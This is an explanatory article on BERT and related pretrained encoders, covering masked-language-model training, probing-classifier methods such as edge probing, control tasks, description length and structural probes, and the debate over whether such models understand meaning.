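# What BERT and its relatives understood: probing pretrained encoders and the debate over form and meaning

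## What pretrained encoders are and why people asked what they knew

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is the best-known pretrained encoder, a kind of neural network for processing text. Researchers at Google released it in the autumn of 2018. An encoder turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, using the words on both sides of it. "Pretrained" means that its makers first trained it on a large body of ordinary writing, with no particular use in mind, so that other people could adapt it to their own tasks with fairly little labelled data. BERT and its many variants set records on tests of language processing, but nobody could explain why in any detail. The effort to find out what these networks had learned about grammar, meaning and the world was nicknamed BERTology. There was also a more philosophical dispute over whether a system that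 learns only from text can learn what the text means.

### From a sentence to vectors

BERT's software first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries, which are either whole words or fragments of rarer words. If each word in the sentence "a dog bites the man" counts as one token, the software looks up a learned vector for each word, then adds a second vector that encodes the word's position and a third that marks which of two stretches of text it belongs to. At this stage the vector for "dog" contains no information from "bites" or "man".

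The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The design is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between words, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes three new vectors for every word: a query, a key and a value. To update "bites", the head compares the query of "bites" with the key of each word in the sentence, "bites" included, and converts the five scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the five value vectors under those weights. For word *i*:

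output(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) · value(j), where w(i,j) = softmaxⱼ( query(i) · key(j) / √d )

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns scores into weights. If a head gives "dog" nearly all the weight, its output for "bites" comes almost entirely from "dog". The layer combines the outputs of its heads. Its second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each word's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received, so earlier information can survive. The layer outputs five vectors, one per word, and the next layer repeats the procedure with its own parameters.

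Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described two sizes of the network.

| | Layers | Numbers per vector | Heads per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 110 million |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 340 million |

For "a dog bites the man", BERT-base produces sixty vectors, one for each word at each of its twelve layers. These are called contextual vectors because each represents a word in a particular sentence. A question such as "what does BERT encode about the word *dog*?" therefore has an answer only for a particular sentence and layer.

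Older tools such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word a single vector, whatever its context. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) gives the example of "bank", which had the same vector in "bank account" as in "bank of the river". Some months before BERT, *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) presented ELMo, which produced contextual vectors by joining the outputs of a left-to-right network and a right-to-left one, whereas every layer of BERT draws on both sides at once.

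### Training on hidden words

A conventional language model learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. This fails for a network that looks in both directions, because after a layer or two the neighbours of the target word already carry information about it, and the network could copy the answer. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid the target, a method they named masked language modelling. The training software picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random. At each picked position, the network's last vector goes into an output layer that assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts all the parameters to raise the probability of the original token. If the original sentence was "a dog bites the man" and the network is given "a dog ___ the man", it does better the more probability it puts on "bites", even though "sees" would make an equally good sentence.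 The exercise is a cloze test, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is for people.

During training, a special mask symbol replaces 80 per cent of the tokens picked for BERT to predict. A random word replaces another 10 per cent, so that "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple", and the last 10 per cent stay unchanged. Because the network is not given any information about which visible words are genuine or which it must predict, it has to maintain a useful vector at every position. When Devlin and colleagues masked every picked token instead, results hardly changed on a test for which they retrained the whole network. When they froze BERT and used its vectors to find the names of people, places and organisations, the score fell from 94.9 to 94.0.

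In BERT's second training task, the network received two passages and had to classify the second as either the true continuation of the first or a random passage from elsewhere. It reached 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. Researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington later found that the task harmed performance and dropped it from RoBERTa, their improved version of BERT.

All the training text came from a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words, without its tables and lists). BERT-base and BERT-large each took four days to train, on 16 and 64 of Google's specialised chips respectively. Nobody gave the models part-of-speech labels, sentence diagrams, a dictionary or pictures.

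Most users then fine-tuned the network by adding one output layer for their task and training all the parameters a little further on labelled examples, which took an hour or less on one of Google's cloud machines. Devlin and colleagues also tried leaving BERT-base frozen and feeding its vectors to a separate, smaller model. The best frozen version scored 96.1 on finding names, compared with 96.4 for the fine-tuned network. The pretrained vectors evidently already contained much of the information the task required, which made them worth studying in themselves.

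### Why hidden words might teach anything

The distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, is much older than neural networks. Its usual sources are the American linguist Zellig Harris and his British contemporary J. R. Firth, whose line "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" appears in most textbooks on language processing. "Dog" and "cat", for example, occur in many of the same contexts, and a network that gives them similar vectors can apply what it learns about one to the other. Masked language modelling uses this idea by training a network to predict hidden words from the words around them.

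Harris and Firth had rather different things in mind. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, asked whether language has a structure with respect to distribution, and treated that as separate from whether it has one with respect to meaning. He defined an element's distribution as the sum of its environments, which consist of other linguistic elements. Firth's "company" also included the situation in which people speak. On the weak version of the distributional hypothesis, distribution is good evidence about meaning, while on the strong version it is all there is to meaning. BERT's success bears on the weak version, and much of the later debate over form and meaning is about how far one can get from there to the strong one.

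### Dependency trees

To ask whether a network has learned grammar, researchers need some way of writing grammar down. Many of them chose the dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. For the running example it looks like this:

```
bites
├── dog   (subject)
│   └── a     (determiner)
└── man   (object)
    └── the   (determiner)
```

The main verb is the root and depends on no other word. "Dog" and "man" depend on the verb, one as its subject and the other as its object, and each article depends on its noun. The five words are therefore joined by four links. The distance between any two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dog" and "man" are two links apart, and "a" and "the" are four apart.

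Words that are close together in the tree are often far apart in the sentence. In "the dog near the cats bites the man", the noun immediately before the verb is "cats", but the subject is "dog", which is one link from "bites" in the tree and makes the verb singular. A network that matched verbs to the nearest noun would get such sentences wrong, so researchers took success on them as a sign that the network used something more like the tree. Annotators disagree about some details, such as whether "near" or "cats" should head the phrase "near the cats", so a tree is one of several possible analyses of a sentence. BERT's training data didn't include any of these trees.

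### Scores, and the word "understand"

A run of test results made all this urgent. In April 2018 the computational linguist Sam Bowman and his collaborators published GLUE, a set of nine tasks meant to measure language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* tells the story. The best systems at first scored no more than 69 out of 100. OpenAI's first GPT, a left-to-right model, reached 72.8 in June, and BERT reached 80.5 in October. Bowman's group added human scores only in February 2019, and within months a BERT-based system from Microsoft had passed them. On SQuAD, which tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the best combination of BERT models scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for humans.

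Metz (2018), in *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, reported in the New York Times that BERT had matched people at choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, on a test it "was not even designed to take". Both claims need some qualification. BERT-large scored 86.3 per cent, compared with 85.0 for an expert and 88.0 for the combined answers of five people, but both human figures were based on only 100 questions. Devlin and colleagues had also fine-tuned BERT on the test's own training questions. Still, the earlier systems in their comparison scored below 60 per cent after training on the same questions, apart from GPT at 78.

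As benchmark scores rose, people increasingly described the models as understanding language. Devlin and colleagues had introduced BERT's second training task as a way to get "a model that understands sentence relationships". A year later Google put BERT into its search engine and, in *Understanding searches better than ever before*, advertised "BERT's ability to understand the intent behind your search". The post's main example was a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa. The old system had not accounted for the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Abril (2019) repeated the claim in Fortune, in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*, describing AI "that can better understand natural language". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected that such claims of understanding were overstated.

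Handling "to" correctly in the visa query does little to settle whether the model understood the question. A reader who understood it would get "to" right, which is why the word "understand" was tempting, but so would a system that had picked up a narrow regularity about "to" and country names. Tal Linzen, a computational linguist then at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta Magazine that he wanted to know whether these models understood language or were "picking up weird tricks that happen to work" on the usual data sets. A benchmark score cannot distinguish the two, so researchers began to look for evidence that could.

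### BERTology and its kinds of evidence

Research on what BERT knew grew quickly. The standard survey is *A Primer in BERTology*, by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020). Anna Rogers recalled in The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* that the first version, in February 2020, covered about 40 papers. By June there were over a hundred, and the published version covers more than 150. Rogers and her coauthors stopped adding papers in August because they had run out of pages. Google had made the code and the trained network free to download, so a small university group could study the same model as everyone else. Another reason, according to Rogers and colleagues, was that most people could not afford to retrain networks of this size with one thing changed, which would have been the obvious experiment, so researchers examined the trained network instead. The work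 continued long after the survey, and *The Grammar of Transformers*, by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), reviewed 337 studies of syntax alone.

The findings of these studies are hard to combine. Rogers and colleagues warn that different methods can give contradictory results on the same network, and they cite a case in which RoBERTa did worse than BERT with one procedure for extracting trees and better with another. Such conflicts arise partly because the methods test different things.

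Probes are small supervised models that researchers train on a frozen network's vectors, for example to tell subjects from objects. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the vectors, but not that the network uses it. Because the probe has its own parameters, it may also have learned part of the task itself. In studies of attention, researchers test whether the weights of a particular head line up with a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. Researchers who study the geometry of the vectors can start without labels. They measure distances and directions, for example to see how much the vector for "bank" changes from one sentence to the next.

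Behavioural tests look only at the network's predictions, for example whether it gives "bites" a higher probability than "bite" after "the dog near the cats". They show what the network does with that input but may reveal little about how, and Rogers cautions that we learn little about the fine-tuned versions that people mostly used by testing the pretrained network this way. Interventions are the most direct way to find out what a network relies on. The experimenter alters something inside it, for instance by removing the information about parts of speech from its vectors, and checks whether the predictions get worse. Finally, arguments and proofs address what any system could learn from text, however large it is and however well it scores.

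## Probing classifiers: reading grammar and meaning from a frozen network

To test whether the sixth layer of BERT-base encodes parts of speech, a researcher freezes the network, so that none of its parameters can change, and runs it on sentences in which people have labeled every word as a noun, a verb, an article and so on. "A dog bites the man" yields five vectors of 768 numbers from that layer, each paired with a label. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, on many thousands of these pairs and then tests it on sentences outside the training set. If it labels those words correctly, layer six contains information about parts of speech in a form the probe could learn to extract.

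The simplest probe is linear. For each part of speech, it multiplies the vector's 768 numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, then predicts the part of speech with the highest total. Other probes put one or two hidden layers between the vector and the label. These small neural networks can detect more complicated patterns, and researchers disagree about whether that is an advantage.

A part-of-speech score of 90 per cent means little on its own, because a word like "dog" is nearly always a noun and a probe can label it correctly without using the rest of the sentence. Researchers therefore run the same probe on vectors that ignore context, and often on a copy of the network with random parameters. Probes do surprisingly well on the untrained network because it still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021; journal version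 2022), a critical review of the method, also recommends comparing the score with an upper bound, such as human accuracy or the score of a system built for the task.

### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used one procedure, which they named edge probing, for eight kinds of task. An edge is a labelled link between two stretches of text, such as the "subject" link between "dog" and "bites". Some tasks label a single stretch instead. The probe receives only the contextual vectors of the words inside those stretches, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors. It combines the vectors of each stretch into one by a learned weighted average and passes the result through a small network.

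The table gives F1 scores for BERT-large and for a probe on BERT's context-free word vectors. F1 balances missed labels against false ones and has a maximum of 100.

| Task | What the probe has to label | Words alone | BERT-large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" as a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" as a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | one word as the subject of another | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
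| Entities | "Disney" as an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | who pushed and who was pushed | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference | whether "it" refers to "Disney" | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Coreference, hard cases | pronouns that syntax leaves open | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles | whether the pusher was aware of pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | a burst as the effect of pressure | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

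Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helped mostly with syntax and much less with meaning, which describes the older networks in their study well. With ELMo, context added 13.6 points on dependencies, but only 4.7 and 1.0 on two sets of proto-roles, and nothing on the hard pronouns. Within semantic roles, ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles such as the doer of an action, which follow closely from syntax, and 8.8 on roles such as purpose and cause.

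BERT-large fits the conclusion less well, since it gained as much on ordinary coreference as on dependencies. Its score of 61.4 on the hard pronouns may also be progress, but chance is about 50 and the margin of error is six points either way. The largest gain came on relations, which is supposed to be a semantic task. Tenney and colleagues suspected that a single word such as "caused" often reveals the relation. When they gave the context-free probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it closed more than 70 per cent of its gap with ELMo. How much more syntax than semantics an encoder captures therefore depends a good deal on which tasks count as semantic.

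They also checked where ELMo's gains came from. A version with random parameters above the word vectors produced some of the improvement, but training accounted for over 70 per cent of it. Much of the useful context was close by, since a probe using context-free word vectors closed 79 per cent of its gap with ELMo when it was also given two words on either side. That probe did badly on links between distant words, whereas ELMo's score on dependencies was only seven points lower for words eight tokens further apart than for adjacent words.

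### Do the layers form a pipeline?

Language software used to work in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, the next built a syntactic tree, and later ones found names, assigned semantic roles and worked out what pronouns referred to. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used two measures, both based on the edge-probing tasks, to test whether the 24 layers of BERT-large follow the same order.

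For the first measure, the probe draws on a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights as it trains. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ, and the weights add up to one, the task's centre of gravity is

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

A probe that put half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 8 would have a centre of gravity of 6. The second measure uses a series of probes. One has access only to the context-free vectors at layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on upwards. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, and the average layer, weighted by these gains, is

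expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If layer 1 added six points, layer 5 added two and no other layer added anything, the expected layer would be (1 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 8 = 2.

Tenney and colleagues reported the same order on both measures: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers suggested that shallow cues settle the easy cases early and that difficult cases need more layers. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were hardly concentrated at all.

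They claimed only that the order held on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes limited to the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Probes that could also use higher layers identified it as the thing "smoked", then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Here, information about semantic roles seems to have corrected an earlier classification, which a strict pipeline would not allow.

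Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion from ten tasks about whole sentences. They probed each layer of BERT-base separately, using the vector of a special token that opens every input, and described a hierarchy with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. On the tense of the main verb, the trained network scored 90.0 at layer 9, which was 28 points higher than an untrained BERT. On sentence length, it scored 69.5 at the top layer, which was 21 points lower, evidently because training had made room for other information at the expense of this trivial feature.

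The hierarchy is less clear in their numbers. The two surface tasks peaked low, at layers 3 and 4, but the peaks for the three syntactic tasks (layers 6, 7 and 9) overlapped with those for the five semantic tasks (layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12). Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the ordering with Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they match and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Some of the peaks were also slight. Scores for tense, for example, varied by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

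Niu and colleagues then turned to the BERT-large study. The pipeline order correlated weakly with the centre of gravity (0.32) and very strongly with the expected layer (0.93), but they argued that the expected layer is hard to interpret. It treats layer numbers as quantities that can be averaged, and the gains on the most semantic tasks are too spread out for their average to identify any particular place. For all eight tasks, the largest single gain came within the first four layers. They called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive" and found the data equally compatible with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

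With only eight or ten tasks, a weak correlation is not good evidence that there is no order. The labels are also open to dispute. Jawahar and colleagues counted tense and subject number as semantic, but Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that both are arguably syntactic. Surface features such as sentence length do seem to be most accessible in the lower layers. The more commonly repeated claim, that syntax comes before semantics, has much weaker support.

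### Control tasks

The pipeline studies take it for granted that a probe's score tells us about the network. But a probe that trains on 40,000 labelled sentences might simply learn which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn for itself. For every word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to all occurrences of that word. "Dog" might become an adverb in every sentence and "bites" an article. Since the new tags have nothing to do with English, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is then

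selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for the first layer of ELMo show why this matters.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy. However, the large one can learn an arbitrary list of tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 on real sentences and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout, the usual remedy, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not reliably raise selectivity, but a much smaller hidden layer did.

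Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe might be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

This last point is also a weakness of the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard. Other results in the paper suggested the opposite, so it questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Although the tags are random, the vectors contain the word's identity, which is easier to extract from some networks than from others. Selectivity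 is therefore more reliable for choosing between probes on the same vectors than for ranking layers or networks. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences.

Control tasks have nonetheless become a routine check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses them for part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes in general. Researchers have also adapted the idea to new confounds. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states of a Llama model and a Qwen model lead to success when the experimenters transplant them. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's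 position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 with the Llama model and 0.26 with the Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 1 bit when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits when the probability is 0.9. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total number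 of bits must account for the probe as well.

One solution, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's parameters, and so favours small probes. The other, the online code, avoids sending them at all. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without any model, at log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on what Bob has received and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on the larger set and carry on until Bob has everything:

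total bits = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe after block *i*. If the vectors display a property clearly, a few examples are enough to learn it and the later blocks are cheap. A property that the probe has to memorise word by word stays expensive for longer.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the context-free vectors at layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would make its selectivity negative. But the code was shorter for the real tags, as expected, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. At layer 1 the difference was far larger, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The variational code also prunes units the probe doesn't need. At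 layer 0, the probe's hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and ended with 33 and 49 for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Description length was also less sensitive to the design of the probe. Across ten designs tested at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The measure gives a fairly precise meaning to the idea that some information is easier to extract than other information, though the result still depends on arbitrary choices of probe type and data set.

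### Can vectors contain more grammar than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. People often describe probing as a way to find out how much information about grammar a network's vectors contain. The standard measure of this is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a grammatical label *T* and a vector *R*,

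I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one knows the vector and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. In their English data, a word's part of speech carried 3.61 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on the vectors of multilingual BERT reduced that to 0.23.

Their argument needs only two steps. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence *S* without any further source of information, and processing cannot add information about the label, so I(T; BERT(S)) cannot be greater than I(T; S). In the other direction, two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors. One could therefore in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, which means that nothing has been lost either. The two quantities are equal:

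I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

So the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the string of words does. The proof requires no experiment and does not depend on anything BERT learned. It also applies to a BERT with random parameters, as long as different sentences still get different vectors.

Contrary to Hewitt and Liang, Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, because a probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the vectors. They also saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since learning words is part of learning a language.

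In experiments on eleven languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and always by less than 9 per cent. It provided more information about dependency labels in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12 per cent. In several languages, including Turkish and Basque, BERT's vectors were estimated to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's. In theory this is impossible, because one can recover the word from its contextual vector and then look up its fastText vector. The probe had failed to learn to do this from a limited number of examples.

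This failure suggests the reply to the objection. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Likewise, training may rearrange the information in a sentence so that a simple procedure, such as the network's next layer, can use it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction is a legitimate subject of study and urged the field to define it properly, which Voita and Titov's code lengths partly do. Unlike I(T; R), ease of extraction can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Belinkov similarly concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a network's vectors are hard to defend, but that with good controls researchers can compare how extractable a property is.

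### Information that a network does not need

A network may not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both the past and present tense.

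A probe for tense was 82.8 per cent accurate on a network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9 per cent accurate on the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Chance was 50 per cent. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent for the same design, still above chance. In an experiment on artificial data, probes detected a property in the networks well above chance, although it was random noise with respect to the networks' task.

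These were small networks of an older type than BERT. BERT, by contrast, is trained to predict hidden words, a task that draws on nearly everything in a text, including tense, which helps it choose between "bites" and "bit". The experiment is more of a warning about fine-tuned models, because finding tense in a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses tense to answer questions.

Belinkov considers this gap between presence and use a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, without reference to the network's own predictions, so testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. He also points out that probing can find only what researchers have thought to look for and what somebody has annotated, often only in English. He adds that most published comparisons are between networks that differ in both training data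 and design, so it is hard to tell which explains a difference in scores.

### Which probes are coherent?

The dispute between simple and powerful probes was still open when Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, approached it from another side. They asked which kinds of probe make sense at all, given that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Take two language models that give identical output scores for every input. Their last hidden vectors may look completely different, because one model can store a rotated or stretched version of what the other stores and undo the change in its output layer. Lee and Kondor proved that, under mild conditions, this is the only way they can differ. The vectors *h* and *h′* of the two models satisfy

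h′ = A h + b

for some invertible matrix *A* and fixed vector *b*. If a family of probes could detect a property in *h* but not in *h′*, its results would depend on the accidental choice of coordinates. Probes that may use only a few selected entries of the vector have exactly this fault.

Their second requirement is that the probes be shallow, meaning that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite set. The only families that meet both conditions consist of all polynomials in the vector's entries up to some chosen degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of entries, and it includes the structural probe for syntax trees, which uses squared distances. For one of BERT-base's 768-number vectors, a linear probe needs 769 weights per label and a full quadratic probe needs 296,065, so Lee and Kondor used a compressed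 form of the quadratic probe.

On a task that involves agreement between separate words, the compressed quadratic probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. A linear probe can therefore miss structure that a slightly richer one finds, which gives Pimentel and colleagues some support. However, the theorem does not justify using ever larger neural networks as probes. It does not cover networks with a trainable hidden layer of fixed size, because the sum of two such networks is generally a bigger network. It also does not determine the degree, which the researcher must choose. The proof that coordinates are arbitrary in this way covers only the last hidden layer, whereas most claims about BERT concern the layers below it.

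## Recovering whole syntax trees from distances between word vectors

An edge probe labels one link at a time, between words the researcher has already chosen. A network could do well on such tests even if its vectors did not encode a whole tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for the whole tree at once by asking whether words that are close in the dependency tree also have BERT vectors that are close together.

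Stanford NLP's blog post about the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" could be a sentence by themselves, but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is several links away. If the hypothesis is right, "chef" should also be closer than "store" to "was" on the map, even though "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence.

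### From vectors to a tree

BERT's vectors also contain information about meaning, position and much else, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances to match the tree. The structural probe first applies a linear transformation, a matrix *B* of learned weights that turns each vector *h* into a new vector *Bh*. The same matrix serves for every word in every sentence. The squared distance between words *i* and *j* is then

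d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In other words, the probe subtracts one vector from the other, transforms the difference, squares each entry and adds up the squares. Training looks for the matrix whose squared distances come closest to the distances in trees that people have annotated:

min over B of Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here d_T is the number of links between two words in the tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence *s*. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the loss. BERT's weights stay fixed while the probe trains.

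For a new sentence, the software computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every word with the smallest possible total distance. One way to find it is to link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the tree's links that are correct.

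Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, with its own matrix B, to predict each word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root. The probe estimates depth as the squared length of the transformed vector, ‖Bh‖². The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### Why the distances are squared

In the syntax tree for "a dog bites", "dog" is linked to both other words. Suppose the transformed vectors are (0,0) for "a", (1,0) for "dog" and (1,1) for "bites".

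| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, dog | 1 | 1² + 0² = 1 | 1 |
| dog, bites | 1 | 0² + 1² = 1 | 1 |
| a, bites | 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1.41 |

The squared distances equal the tree distances because the two links are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up by Pythagoras's theorem. Hewitt and Manning had found that squaring worked better in practice but did not explain why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) explained it mathematically in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* and named this kind of arrangement a Pythagorean embedding.

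Plain distances could also fit this chain, with the three words at 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line. But they fail when a word has three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the word and two links from the other dependents, so the word would have to lie halfway between any two of them. The second and third dependents would then both lie directly opposite the first, at the same point, and the distance between them would be 0 instead of 2.

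With squared distances, every tree fits. The construction puts the root at the origin, gives each link a direction of its own at right angles to all the others, and places each word one unit away from the word it depends on. "A dog bites the man" has four links and so needs four dimensions:

```
bites  (0,0,0,0)
dog    (1,0,0,0)
a      (1,1,0,0)
man    (0,0,1,0)
the    (0,0,1,1)
```

"A" and "the" differ by 1 in all four entries, so their squared distance is 4, the number of links between them. In general, a path of *m* links consists of *m* perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance between its ends is *m*. A tree of *n* words has *n* − 1 links and therefore fits into *n* − 1 dimensions. The squared length of each vector is also the word's depth, which is 2 for "a".

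Coenen and colleagues pointed out that random steps of about unit length would produce nearly the right distances, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. This makes the geometry plausible for a network to learn, but BERT matches it only roughly. When they applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to BERT-large, the average squared length of a link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. They took these systematic differences as a sign that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

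### Results on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal sentences with annotated syntax. In the table, the distance correlation measures how well the probe ranks all pairs of words in a sentence by their true distance, and 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

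| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| Randomly initialised network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |

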